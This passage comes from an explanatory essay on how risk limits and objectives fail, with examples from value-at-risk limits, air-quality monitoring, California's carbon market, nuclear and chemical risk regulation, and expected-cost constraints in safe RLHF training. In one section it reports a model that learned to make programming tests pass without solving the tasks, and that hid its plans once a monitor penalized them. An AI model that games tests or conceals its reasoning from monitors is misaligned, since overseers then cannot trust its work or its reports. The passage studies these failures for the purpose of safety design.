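An objective that includes every attribute can also fail, as the mean of all 100 districts does. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to agents that care about all the same attributes as people, and finds conditions under which optimizing their objectives is still catastrophic. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent whose proxy gives a little reward for an intermediate step toward a goal. Reaching the goal gives far more reward, but the agent then has to wait a long time before it can try again. It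 gets a higher average reward by staying at the intermediate step forever, even though that step is worthless to the people it works for.

### Investors with a limit on the chance of loss

Banks commonly limit *value at risk* (VaR), the loss they have only a given chance, such as 5%, of exceeding. This limits how often large losses happen but not how large they are. A water regulator could make the same mistake by letting at most 5% of districts exceed 50 units. The company would put 400 units in five districts and 50 in the rest.

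In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, Basak and Shapiro (2001) worked out what a rational investor does under such a limit. They assume the investor dislikes risk, cares only about wealth at a final date, and can buy a payoff for any possible state of the market. The limit requires wealth at that date to be above a floor with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

In a small example, an investor has $100 and logarithmic utility, so they spend on payoffs in each market state in proportion to that state's probability. A payoff of $1 in a good market costs 64 cents, in a middling one 24 cents and in a bad one 12 cents. The limit allows at most a 5% chance of ending below $80.

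| Market | Probability | Final wealth, no limit | Final wealth, VaR limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 80% | $125.00 | $118.80 |
| Middling | 15% | $62.50 | $80.00 |
| Bad | 5% | $41.70 | $39.60 |

To comply, the investor has to spend $19.20 instead of $15 on the middling market. The extra $4.20 comes out of the spending on the other two, so the investor loses more in the bad market than with no limit.

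Basak and Shapiro prove that this pattern is general. The investor leaves the worst states uninsured, up to a total probability of exactly $\alpha$, because insurance costs most there. The investor's tastes and wealth don't affect which states those are. Under more specific assumptions about utility and prices, they also prove that the expected shortfall from large losses is at least as high as without the limit. They recommend limiting the expected loss instead, measured by the cost of insuring against it. If that cost were limited to $3, the investor in the example would keep $55 in the bad market.

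Their limit applies only at the final date. As that date approaches, an investor whose wealth is falling toward the uninsured states may buy more stock, hoping to get back to the floor. *Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits* shows that the problem disappears if the bank recalculates the VaR limit as trading goes on, which is common practice. The investor then always takes less risk than one without a limit, and extreme losses become less likely. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) found that the problem is also milder when prices can jump. So the result is a warning about limits checked only at the end, and it doesn't show that VaR limits generally make banks more dangerous.

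### Cleaner air on monitored days

Air-quality rules in the United States provide a good field test because many official monitors measure fine particles only once every six days, on dates the EPA publishes a year ahead. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data to estimate pollution on the other five days around 1,193 monitoring sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013.

Particle levels were on average 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. The weather has no six-day cycle, and Zou found no such gap around sites that measure every day or around monitors for pollutants without a legal standard. At 490 sites that closed, the gap was about 2.1% while the monitor ran and vanished afterward, although the monitoring calendar continued.

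The gap is small on average. Counties with clean air showed none, but it exceeded 7% when a county's particle level had been above the annual standard the previous month. In those cases, a monitor that runs one day in six would understate average pollution by more than 5%.

Local governments seem to be partly responsible for the gap. On monitored days, they were 10% more likely to issue a public warning asking people to drive less and save energy. That accounts for only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so it can't explain the whole gap. Large gaps were also more common in places with many wood-product factories, which often run below capacity and so may be able to choose when to pollute.

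Closing a monitor raised pollution on the formerly monitored days and had little effect on the others. So the schedule probably made the few monitored days cleaner rather than making unmonitored days dirtier, and the regulator mistook those cleaner days for typical ones.

An operator can also turn a monitor off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 American monitors for strategic shutdowns and found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas. Handing the monitors to outside firms may not solve this. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* found that air pollution in Chinese cities dropped around when the cities signed contracts with the firms that ran their monitoring stations.

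### California's carbon market

Since 2013 California has capped the total greenhouse gas emissions of large polluters. Each needs a permit for every metric ton it emits, and they can trade permits. The total is the right variable for the climate, because a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. But the same chimneys also emit fine particles and nitrogen oxides, which harm people downwind, and the cap doesn't restrict where that harm occurs.

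Theory doesn't predict who loses. Suppose two plants must cut emissions by 40 tons between them, and each further ton costs more than the last. If costs rise three times as fast at the plant near a poor neighborhood, it cuts 10 tons under trading and the other cuts 30. If costs rise three times as fast at the other plant, the figures reverse and the poor neighborhood gains more.

*Carbon trading, co-pollutants, and environmental equity* (Cushing, Blaustein-Rejto and colleagues, 2018) compared emissions under California's carbon trading program in 2013–2015 with emissions in 2011–2012. In-state greenhouse gas emissions rose at 52% of the regulated facilities. Companies had reduced the program's total mainly by importing cleaner electricity from other states. Among neighborhoods within 2.5 miles of a facility, 47% of those where emissions rose were officially disadvantaged, compared with 31%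 of those where emissions fell. When a facility's greenhouse gas emissions changed by 1%, its fine particle emissions changed by about 0.66% in the same direction.

*Do Environmental Markets Cause Environmental Injustice?* (Hernandez-Cortes and Meng, 2020) reached the opposite conclusion. It compared regulated facilities with smaller unregulated ones and used a wind model to calculate where the pollution went. The program reduced emissions of greenhouse gases, particles and nitrogen oxides by 3% to 9% a year between 2012 and 2017. The gap in pollution between disadvantaged and other areas had been widening before 2013. The program narrowed this gap by 6% to 10% a year, though the gap widened in a few disadvantaged parts of Los Angeles County.

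Hernandez-Cortes and Meng (2022) argue in *The Importance of Causality and Pollution Dispersal in Quantifying Pollution Disparity Consequences* that the earlier study can't separate the market's effect from that of, say, energy prices, because it had no unregulated facilities for comparison. They add that a 2.5-mile circle is arbitrary, because pollution can travel more than 20 miles. *Up in the Air* (Pastor, Ash and colleagues, 2022) had objected that Hernandez-Cortes and Meng's own method, which assumes that larger emitters make larger cuts, was bound to find an improvement. They reply that they tested that assumption.

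The objection about coverage is harder to answer. To isolate the market's effect, Hernandez-Cortes and Meng left out facilities that other climate policies also regulate, so their main sample covers only 5% of the state's reported greenhouse gas emissions. *Environmental Justice and Carbon Pricing* points out that the missing refineries and power plants produced three-quarters of the emissions under the program. Adding such facilities gave similar results, but that makes the market's effect hard to separate from the effects of the other policies.

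Hernandez-Cortes and Meng have the better evidence about cause, but only for a small part of the market. For the rest, nobody has shown whether trading moved pollution toward poorer areas. Pastor and Morello-Frosch (2024) write in *Cap-and-Trade* that everyone agrees the disparities existed before the market and that its side benefits are unequal. Hernandez-Cortes and Meng warn that a market could widen disparities elsewhere, and recommend separate policies to protect disadvantaged communities. Koolik, Bullard and colleagues find in *Eliminating air pollution disparities requires more than emission reduction* that large cuts in total emissions don't sufficiently reduce relative disparities in exposure.

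### AI agents that learn to avoid a monitor

AI developers have seen the same behavior in training. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A second model read its written reasoning and flagged the plans to cheat. When the developers penalized flagged reasoning strongly, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. The monitor's count of bad reasoning improved, while the harm moved to where the monitor couldn't detect it. (A limit on a language model's *average* harm score has the water company's problem too, because good answers to some prompts can offset bad answers to others.)

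### Random checks

An inspector who tests the same ten districts every day will never find contamination in the other 90. If the inspector instead picks ten at random each day, the chance of testing at least one of the three contaminated districts is about 27% on any given day and about 96% over ten days.

A fine can then deter the company. The harmful plan earns about $880 a day more than the best harmless one, so a fine above roughly $3,200 makes it unprofitable. But a controller whose objective includes no penalty for getting caught will continue the harmful plan until somebody stops it. Random checks are also least likely to catch concentrated harm. If only one district is contaminated, the daily chance of finding it is 10%.

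Zou reports that the EPA chose a fixed calendar partly because random dates would have cost more to administer. More frequent checks may be a practical alternative to random dates. At sites that measured every third day, the average gap was below 0.3% and not statistically significant, though Zou found signs of gaming at some of them. Measuring daily cost about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 on the six-day schedule.

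### Zones that change

Inspectors who can measure only mixtures, such as one pooled sample from ten districts, can still redraw the zones after the company has set the levels. This makes it risky to concentrate units in a few districts. Suppose the company has put 100 units in one district of each old zone. It passes only if every new zone contains exactly one of those ten districts, and the chance of that is about 0.06%. The company can be sure of passing without treating more water only if every district has 10 units.

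This costs the company more than a limit of 50 in each district would, because it also rules out harmless differences. So if an inspector can measure every district, the separate limits are better.

The new zones also have to be unpredictable. Suppose the city is a ten-by-ten grid of districts, and the inspector alternates between using the rows and the columns as zones. The company can put 100 units in each district on the diagonal and pass both tests every time. The zones are hard to keep secret from a system that learns by trial and error, since every pass or failure reveals something about them.

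### Changing the objective or the agent

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study two remedies within their model. One is to forbid the agent from changing any attribute that its objective omits. Every gain in the proxy is then a real gain, but the agent needs to know which attributes those are, and the list is long and mostly unwritten.

The other is to keep updating the objective. At regular intervals, people choose the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use, and the agent works on those. In the content example, these are whichever attributes are lowest. This guarantees improvement for a while if the agent doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If the agent may destroy much of one attribute for a tiny gain in another, the only plan safe in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. People must also be able to observe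 the neglected attributes, and a coarse model prevents this.

A developer can also make the agent optimize less. If the water company only has to save $1,005,000 a day, it can do so with 10 units in every district. But the harmful plan also meets that target, so the company no longer has a reason to prefer that plan but could still choose it.

In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed a *quantilizer*, which comes with a bound. It starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as the plans that human operators would make, and picks at random from the best-scoring fraction $q$ of them. It can't choose any plan more than $1/q$ times as often as the operators would, so for any nonnegative measure of harm,

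$$E_{\text{quantilizer}}[\text{harm}] \le \frac{1}{q}\,E_{\text{operators}}[\text{harm}].$$

This holds even for harm that nobody thought to measure. Suppose one in 100,000 of the operators' plans would poison a district. A quantilizer that picks from the best 1% picks such a plan at most once in 1,000 times on average. With a new plan every day, that still allows about one poisoning every three years. A smaller $q$ saves more money but weakens the bound.

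## Should a risk limit protect each person or the whole population?

A quantilizer's bound limits the total expected harm across everyone, so the same few people could still suffer most of it. Regulators of chemical plants and nuclear reactors have had to decide whether to limit the total risk, the risk to each person, or both.

### One death per century

*Individual risk* is the probability per year that a hazard kills or seriously harms a particular person. *Societal risk* is the frequency of accidents that harm at least a given number of people. Engineers usually plot it as an *FN curve*, in which $F(N)$ is the number of accidents per year that kill $N$ or more people.

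Both measures give the same number of *expected deaths* per year. If $r_i$ is person $i$'s risk of death, then

$$\text{expected deaths}=\sum_i r_i=\sum_{N\ge1}F(N).$$

The second sum works because an accident that kills three people counts once in each of $F(1)$, $F(2)$ and $F(3)$.

Suppose that three hazards each cause 0.01 expected deaths a year, or one per century:

- A slow leak gives each of 10,000 residents a one-in-a-million chance of dying each year, and kills them one at a time.
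- A dangerous job gives each of ten people a chance of one in 1,000, and also kills them one at a time.
- A toxic cloud escapes from a plant once every 10,000 years and kills 100 of the 10,000 people who live around it. The wind decides which 100, so each resident's risk is one in a million.

Individual risk and the FN curve cannot replace each other. The leak and the job have the same FN curve, although the risk to each person differs by a factor of 1,000. The leak and the cloud have the same individual risks, but only the cloud can kill 100 people at once.

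### British and Dutch limits

The best-known British limits come from *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a 2001 guide from the Health and Safety Executive, the country's workplace safety regulator. Under the guide, a yearly risk of death above one in 1,000 is unacceptable for nearly all workers. For members of the public who have a risk imposed on them, the limit is one in 10,000. Below one in a million, the risk is "broadly acceptable" and regulators don't usually ask for further reductions. Between these levels, companies must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

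HSE proposed that the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people at a single industrial site should be no more than one in 5,000 per year. It based this figure on a cluster of industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed the reports on the risks there, and after improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable.

Dutch regulators have been much stricter about large accidents. They limit individual risk to one in a million per year wherever there are homes, calculated for an imaginary person who is always there and unprotected. For group risk, they used a guide value of $F(N)=10^{-3}/N^2$ for accidents with at least ten deaths. That allows ten deaths once in 100,000 years but 100 deaths only once in 10 million years. Local authorities could exceed the guide value if they justified the decision. Under a planning law in force since January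 2024, they instead consider group risk within the areas that a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could reach.

| | Leak | Job | Toxic cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| British individual limits | Passes | At the limit for workers, 10 times over it for the public | Passes |
| British 50-death criterion | Passes | Passes | Passes, at half the permitted frequency |
| Dutch individual limit | At the limit | 1,000 times over, if the ten people are neighbors | At the limit |
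| Dutch group guide value | Passes | Passes | 1,000 times over |

Engineers often confuse limits on each person's risk with limits on the whole population's risk. A limit on individual risk stays the same however many people share the hazard. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, give the example of someone who wrongly thinks that if one person may bear a risk of one in 100,000, ten people may bear only one in a million each. They also stress that individual risk includes every hazard a person faces, so a company that assesses one accident at a time has to set a lower target for each accident. A site with 20 possible accidents could meet a limit of one in 10,000 for each of them and still give a neighbor a total risk of one in 500.

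### The average person and the most exposed one

A figure for individual risk can be an average. In the late 1990s, the risk of death from gas fires, explosions and carbon monoxide poisoning in Great Britain was one in 1,510,000 per year, averaged over the whole population. This was below the broadly acceptable level, but HSE acted anyway because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and putting their tenants, often young people, in greater danger. If all the deaths had occurred among 1% of the population, each person in that group would have faced a risk of about one in 15,000 per year.

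The safety goals that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 1986 deliberately limit average risk. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death for the *average individual* within a mile of the plant's boundary. Analysts usually translate this into a limit of five in 10 million per year. They average the risk over everyone who lives in that area. A similar goal for cancer deaths covers people within ten miles.

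If 1,000 people live within a mile, the goal allows a total of 0.0005 expected deaths a year. If ten of them live where the wind would carry most releases and the others face no risk, each of the ten could face a risk of one in 20,000 a year, a hundred times the stated goal. The goal doesn't cap total expected deaths either, because a plant with 10,000 neighbors is allowed ten times as many.

There are reasons to use an average. Analysts who look for the most exposed person can combine so many pessimistic assumptions that they describe somebody who doesn't exist, and HSE's guide reports the complaint that limits for individuals often lead to decisions about unrealistic worst cases. Separate American rules also limit the dose that any member of the public may get from a plant's normal operation, so the American goals aren't the public's only protection.

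HSE's advice on new housing near chemical plants avoids both problems by assessing the risk to a hypothetical resident with fixed habits. HSE advises against any significant housing development where this person's risk of death would exceed ten in a million per year, and doesn't object on safety grounds where the risk is below one in a million. Planners can apply this test before anyone has moved in. The test still doesn't account for residents more vulnerable than the hypothetical one, such as people who can't leave quickly.

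### Collective dose and dose constraints

Radiologists usually measure a person's radiation dose in millisieverts (mSv), and the *collective dose* is the sum of everyone's doses. Regulators generally assume that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to dose, with no safe threshold. Each extra millisievert then raises a person's lifetime chance of a fatal cancer by about 0.005 percentage points, according to the *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), a British government review led by the economist John Fingleton. Under this assumption, expected deaths depend only on the collective dose and not on how it is divided among people.

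Suppose a plant has to replace a radioactive valve. Ten ordinary workers would get 10 mSv each, for a collective dose of 100 person-mSv. Four specialists would work faster and get 18 mSv each, for a collective dose of 72 person-mSv. Using the specialists would cause fewer expected deaths and comply with the British legal limit of 20 mSv a year, but each specialist would bear nearly twice the risk of an ordinary worker under the other plan.

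The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations most countries follow, had encouraged planners to weigh the cost of protection against the collective dose it would avoid. To limit the unfairness such calculations can produce, in 1990 it added *dose constraints*, which cap the dose a plan may give any individual from one source. A constraint of 15 mSv would rule out the specialists' plan.

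Constraints also leave room for other sources. The legal limit for a member of the public is 1 mSv a year from all regulated sources, and the ICRP recommends a constraint of at most 0.3 mSv from each. Someone living near three sites would then get no more than 0.9 mSv a year from them.

Collective dose can also mislead in the other direction. A dose of 0.01 mSv to each of 10 million people adds up to five expected deaths, although nobody's risk exceeds one in two million. The ICRP cautions against such sums because nobody knows whether the proportional rule holds at very low doses. If it does, five deaths are still expected, and a limit on individual dose would not prevent them.

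### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Britain and the United States are both reconsidering how far regulators should push doses below the legal limits. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) had used a level of 0.02 mSv a year for people outside a nuclear site, below which its inspectors didn't need to ask for improvements. The figure comes from dividing HSE's one-in-a-million risk by the 5% chance of a fatal cancer per sievert. It is less than a hundredth of the average British dose of 2.7 mSv a year, most of which comes from natural sources and medical procedures, and a quarter of the dose from one transatlantic flight. Fingleton's review called the level overly conservative and found that companies treated it as a target, spending money on reductions that brought no meaningful benefit.

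In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), UK ministers promised that an expert panel would define tolerable risk for the nuclear industry by June 2026. They ruled out changes to the legal dose limits, the proportional model of harm and HSE's general framework. In July, ONR (2026) proposed raising the level to 0.1 mSv without waiting for the panel's findings, though it plans to revise its risk framework once it has them. Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that the government's definitions were over 90 days late at the end of September.

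Under the proportional model, 0.1 mSv a year corresponds to a risk of five in a million per year, five times what HSE calls broadly acceptable. That risk is still small for any one person, but the larger concern is that the same level applies whether a site exposes a hundred people or a million. ONR says it can't set a general limit on workers' collective dose because the number of workers varies between sites. Its inspectors judge collective dose from the average dose in each group of workers, and use separate levels for individuals.

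In July 2026, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed abolishing its requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable". According to Brumfiel (2026), in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, some workers could also get higher doses in special circumstances. The individual limits would otherwise remain, but companies would no longer have to reduce doses already below them, however many people get those doses.

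The nuclear industry wants to go further. World Nuclear News' *New approach to very low radiation doses needed, says nuclear industry* (2026) reports that the World Nuclear Association complains of a double standard, because regulators control very small doses from nuclear plants but not those from food or flights. The comparison is fair on the size of the dose, but passengers choose to fly and benefit from it, while a plant's neighbors may neither have chosen the plant nor benefit from it.

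### Fairness against lives saved

Suppose a regulator can afford only one of two projects. One would cut the annual risk of death for 100,000 residents from 20 in a million to 10 in a million, which prevents one death a year. The other would cut it for ten workers from one in 100 to one in 1,000, which prevents 0.09 deaths a year. A regulator who wants to save as many lives as possible will choose the first project and leave each worker with a one-in-three chance of dying on the job over a 40-year career.

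The argument for the workers is that each of them has far more at stake than any resident. No resident could reasonably demand that a worker accept a one-in-three chance of death to spare that resident a risk of ten in a million a year. The case is stronger if other people get the benefits. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) gives the example of a dam, which endangers the people who live near it but also benefits people farther away.

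But choosing to protect the workers leads to about 0.9 more deaths a year. The residents' deaths are as real as the workers' would have been, even if nobody can say in advance which residents will die.

British regulators combine the two principles. Above the limits, companies must reduce a person's risk almost regardless of cost, on grounds of fairness. Below them, regulators compare costs with benefits, but they expect companies to spend more per death prevented where individual risk is higher. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major-hazard sites and since withdrawn, valued a prevented death at about £1.65 million in 2008 prices. It multiplied this value by a factor that started at 1 for low risks and might reach 10 near the upper limit.

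A device that eliminated either hazard would prevent 0.01 expected deaths a year, or 0.3 over 30 years, a benefit valued at £495,000. For the leak, with a factor of 1, the company would have to install the device only if it cost less than that. For the dangerous job, with a factor of 10, the company would have to spend up to £4.95 million. The expected number of deaths is the same in both cases, but the company would have to spend up to ten times as much to protect the ten workers.

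This weighting may not last. Fingleton's review found the case law behind it inconsistent and recommended requiring companies to take only proportionate measures. In March 2026 the government said it would define the test in legislation. The review's version of the test would still take the level of risk into account, so its effect depends on how much extra weight regulators give to people in the most danger.

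### Are large accidents worse?

The Dutch guide value allows fewer expected deaths from larger accidents. It permits 0.0001 deaths a year from accidents that kill ten people, but only 0.00001 from those that kill 100. Supporters say that, besides killing people, a large accident can overwhelm hospitals, destroy a whole community, and turn the public against an industry.

But each victim loses as much in a small accident as in a large one. If preventing a death in a large accident costs twice as much as preventing one in a small accident, a regulator who insists on doing so saves half as many people for the same money. HSE came to doubt formulas that give extra weight to large accidents. In its guidance, it extended the 50-death criterion to other sizes with the line $F(N)=0.01/N$, which allows the same 0.01 expected deaths for every accident size. It told inspectors to rely mainly on expected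 deaths, and it didn't force companies to reduce risks that were high only for society as a whole.

A more technical objection applies to any such line, however steep. Take a plant whose only possible accident kills 100 people once every 9,000 years. HSE's line allows 100 deaths only once in 10,000 years, so the plant fails. A second plant has accidents of every size up to 1,000 deaths, and follows the line exactly. It passes, even though its expected deaths are

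$$0.01\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1{1000}\right)\approx0.075$$

per year, nearly seven times as many as at the plant that failed. The test checks each point on the curve separately and never adds them up.

FN lines can also give contradictory answers about the same equipment. Suppose one design kills ten people once every 667 years, and another kills 100 people once every 6,667 years. Both are 50% over HSE's line. If a company runs each design for half of every year, accidents with at least ten deaths happen once every 1,212 years, and accidents with 100 deaths once every 13,333 years. The combination passes, although it has as many expected deaths as either design alone.

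Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander criticized FN lines in 1997 for this kind of inconsistency. They preferred to give each accident a weight that depends on the number of deaths, multiply it by the accident's frequency, and limit the sum over all accidents. A regulator can still make the weight rise faster than the number of deaths, and two designs that each exceed the limit can't meet it by alternating. But the sum doesn't depend on who dies, so the regulator also needs a limit on individual risk.

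### What limits on AI risk leave out

Dalrymple and colleagues want the specification of a guaranteed-safe AI system to encode societal risk criteria. If those criteria are FN lines or limits on expected deaths, the world model only has to predict how many people die. An AI system that manages a town's water could then expose the same ten residents to a risk of one in 1,000 every year, and the verifier would get the same result as if the system had exposed 10,000 people to a risk of one in a million. The verifier can rule this out only if the world model predicts a separate risk for each person, or at least for each location and type of person.

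The numbers can't simply carry over to AI either. HSE warned that its 50-death criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations, and may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. It also had to define what counts as one installation, because a company could otherwise divide a dangerous site into parts that each meet the limit. AI developers also have to define what a limit applies to. If it allows each model one catastrophe in 10,000 years, 100 such models would together be allowed one per century.

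Most proposed thresholds for AI concern large accidents. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. It defines this as certain dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 concentrates on harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommended in 2024 that companies set a limit on acceptable risk and use it to decide which capabilities need stronger safeguards. These approaches are sensible for catastrophes, but they barely address the risk to any one user.

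Suppose a chatbot has a billion users and its bad advice gives each of them a one-in-a-million chance of dying every year. The advice would kill about 1,000 people a year. Only a limit on total deaths would catch this, because people die one at a time, so no single incident comes near 50 deaths, and each user's risk is at the edge of what HSE's guideline for individuals treats as broadly acceptable.

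Now suppose that all 1,000 deaths occur among 100,000 users in a mental health crisis. The total is unchanged, but each of these users has a one-in-100 chance of dying, a hundred times the British limit for the public. A developer can't calculate the risk to each of a billion people, but it could do what HSE does for housing and define hypothetical users, including one in such a crisis, and set a risk limit for each. People often use several AI systems, so each system's limit would have to be only part of the total risk a person may bear, as with radiation doses from neighboring nuclear sites.

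## Should a specification limit expected harm, the worst tail or every case?

After deciding whose risk to limit, whoever writes a specification has to decide how to measure that risk. The specification can limit the average harm, the frequency of harm or the severity of the worst cases, or it can forbid harm in every case. The same system can meet one of these limits and violate another.

### Five limits on one data set

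Suppose a developer tests a chatbot on 1,000 prompts and gives each response a cost $C$, where a cost above zero means that the response is unsafe. Nine hundred responses have a cost of −1 and the other 100 have a cost of 5. The developer could use any of these limits:

- An *expected-cost constraint* limits the mean: $E[C]\le0$.
- A *chance constraint* limits how often responses are unsafe: $P(C>0)\le\alpha$.
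- A limit on *value at risk* (VaR) applies to the cost that at most a fraction $\alpha$ of responses exceed: $\text{VaR}_\alpha(C)=\min\{v:P(C\le v)\ge1-\alpha\}\le0$.
- A limit on *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) applies to the mean cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of responses: $\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C)\le0$.
- A *per-case constraint* requires $C\le0$ for every response.

With the limit at zero, the VaR limit is just the chance constraint in another form. For CVaR, training algorithms often use the formula

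$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_\eta\Big\{\eta+\frac1\alpha E[\max(C-\eta,0)]\Big\},$$

because they can adjust $\eta$ and the model together. The per-case constraint also reduces to one number, since every response is safe exactly when the mean of $\max(C,0)$ is zero.

The table compares this chatbot with another that fails less often but more severely.

| Measure | Limit | 100 responses at 5, 900 at −1 | 10 responses at 50, 990 at −1 |
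|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 0 | −0.4 (passes) | −0.49 (passes) |
| Unsafe share | 5% | 10% (fails) | 1% (passes) |
| VaR, worst 5% | 0 | 5 (fails) | −1 (passes) |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 0 | 5 (fails) | 4.1 (fails) |
| Mean of max(cost, 0) | 0 | 0.5 (fails) | 0.5 (fails) |

The second chatbot would still pass the chance constraint if its ten unsafe responses had a cost of 5,000 each, because the constraint ignores severity. A VaR limit has the same weakness, so investors under one can lose more in the worst markets. CVaR accounts for severity but still allows some unsafe responses. A chatbot with 16 responses at a cost of 5 and the rest at −1 would pass, because its worst 100 responses would have a mean cost of −0.04.

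The mean also depends on the size of each cost. If the first chatbot became more guarded on the 900 prompts it already answered safely, and their cost fell from −1 to −10, its mean cost would drop to −8.5 even though the same 100 responses were still unsafe. The chance constraint depends only on which responses have a cost above zero.

### Safety compensation

Language model developers have run into this problem. In 2023 Josef Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF, a version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of responses guide a model's training. Safe RLHF learns one score for helpfulness and another for harm, then maximizes the mean helpfulness score while keeping the mean harm score below a limit.

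*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) points out that under a limit on expected cost, safe responses can offset unsafe ones, which it calls *safety compensation*. In one experiment, the initial model's mean cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the expected-cost constraint made the model no safer, because it already met the constraint.

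Their alternative, a *rectified* constraint, penalizes the mean of $\max(C,0)$. In each training batch, the algorithm maximizes only helpfulness on safe responses and balances helpfulness against safety on unsafe ones. Making a safe response safer doesn't reduce the penalty, so it can't offset an unsafe one. With this constraint, the number of unsafe responses fell.

In Peng and colleagues' comparison of the finished models, Alpaca-7B trained with Safe RLHF had a mean cost of −12.5, far below the limit of zero, but 9.4% of its responses were still unsafe. The rectified method reduced that share to 3.9% and produced more helpful responses. For a smaller Llama model, it reduced the share from 23.3% to 8.5%. These figures come from the same learned cost score that guided training. When GPT-4 evaluated the Alpaca models on a different mix of prompts, it classified 49% of responses as unsafe for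 Safe RLHF and 28% for the rectified method.

Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) show in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* how a developer can end up choosing such a model. One of their models had a mean cost of −9.47, and a second had a mean cost of −0.58 with a spread of ±16.70. They call the second model optimal because it was more helpful and its mean cost was still below the limit of zero. If the spread is a standard deviation and the costs are roughly normally distributed, about 49% of the second model's responses were unsafe.

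### Newer constraints

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 go beyond a simple limit on the mean, but not all of them prevent safety compensation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses sampling error. After training, its algorithm tests the model on held-out data and calculates an upper confidence bound on the model's mean cost. If the bound is above the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. This is a sensible precaution, but the first chatbot in the table would pass easily, since the 95% upper bound on its mean cost is about −0.31.

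*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) subtracts a fixed multiple of $\max(E[C]-d,0)$ from the objective, where $d$ is the limit. This resembles the rectified constraint, but takes the mean before the maximum. The first chatbot's mean $E[C]$ is $-0.4$, so with $d=0$ it gets no penalty, even though its mean of $\max(C,0)$ is 0.5.

Pandit and colleagues use cost scores that run from 0 to 1, so safe responses have no negative costs to offset the unsafe ones. If the mean score may be at most 0.05, then at most 10% of responses can score 0.5 or more, by Markov's inequality. They train the score on labels of "safe" and "unsafe". They argue that scores learned from comparisons can mark a safe response as unsafe only because annotators compared it with safer ones. Such errors especially damage chance and per-case constraints, which depend on a correct boundary between safe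 and unsafe.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole distribution of cost scores for a new model with that for a reference model. It sorts each model's scores and compares the two lists rank by rank. Different weights on the ranks correspond to the mean, VaR or CVaR. With CVaR weights, 97% of responses were safe according to the cost score, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF, though the responses were less helpful. With VaR weights, which concentrate on a single rank, only 88% were safe, and the result varied a lot between training runs. The constraint adds up the improvements and leaves out ranks that got worse, so it guarantees a lower risk only if no rank gets worse.

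Comparing by rank also can't show which prompts changed. If a new model fails on 100 prompts that the old one answered safely, and safely answers the 100 that the old one failed, the sorted lists are identical. Drug trials have the same limitation, but a developer, unlike a doctor, can test both options on the same case by running both models on one prompt.

In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) do this for *fine-tuning*, the further training that adapts a model to a particular task. For each of 5,000 prompts with a known safe response, they measure the degradation $\Delta_i$, how much fine-tuning has lowered that response's log-probability. They require that the share of prompts with $\Delta_i>\tau$ be at most $\alpha$.

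A share changes in jumps, which makes it unsuitable for gradient-based training. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore replace it with a smoother quantity that is never smaller:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max\big(1+\beta(\Delta_i-\tau),\,0\big)\le\alpha.$$

With the reported settings of $\tau=0.1$, $\beta=10$ and $\alpha=0.05$, each term is $10\max(\Delta_i,0)$. The chance constraint therefore reduces to a limit of 0.005 on the mean of $\max(\Delta_i,0)$. By Markov's inequality, this limit ensures that at most 5% of prompts degrade by more than 0.1.

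The algorithm enforces the limit using the condition behind control barrier functions. Training proceeds normally unless the next step would approach the limit too fast. The algorithm then makes the smallest correction that prevents this. The guarantee holds only if the algorithm has the constraint's exact value, but in practice it estimates that value from small batches.

In their tests, half of the fine-tuning examples were harmful. A small Qwen model gave harmful responses to 35% of test prompts before fine-tuning, 55% after ordinary fine-tuning and 34% after fine-tuning with the constraint. Its accuracy at classifying the sentiment of movie reviews was 96% with the constraint and 97% without it. The constraint reduced accuracy on school mathematics much more, from 63% to 27%.

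A limit on degradation can't make an already unsafe model safe. One Llama model gave harmful responses to 79% of the prompts before fine-tuning and to 78–79% after fine-tuning with the constraint.

### Are per-case limits too brittle?

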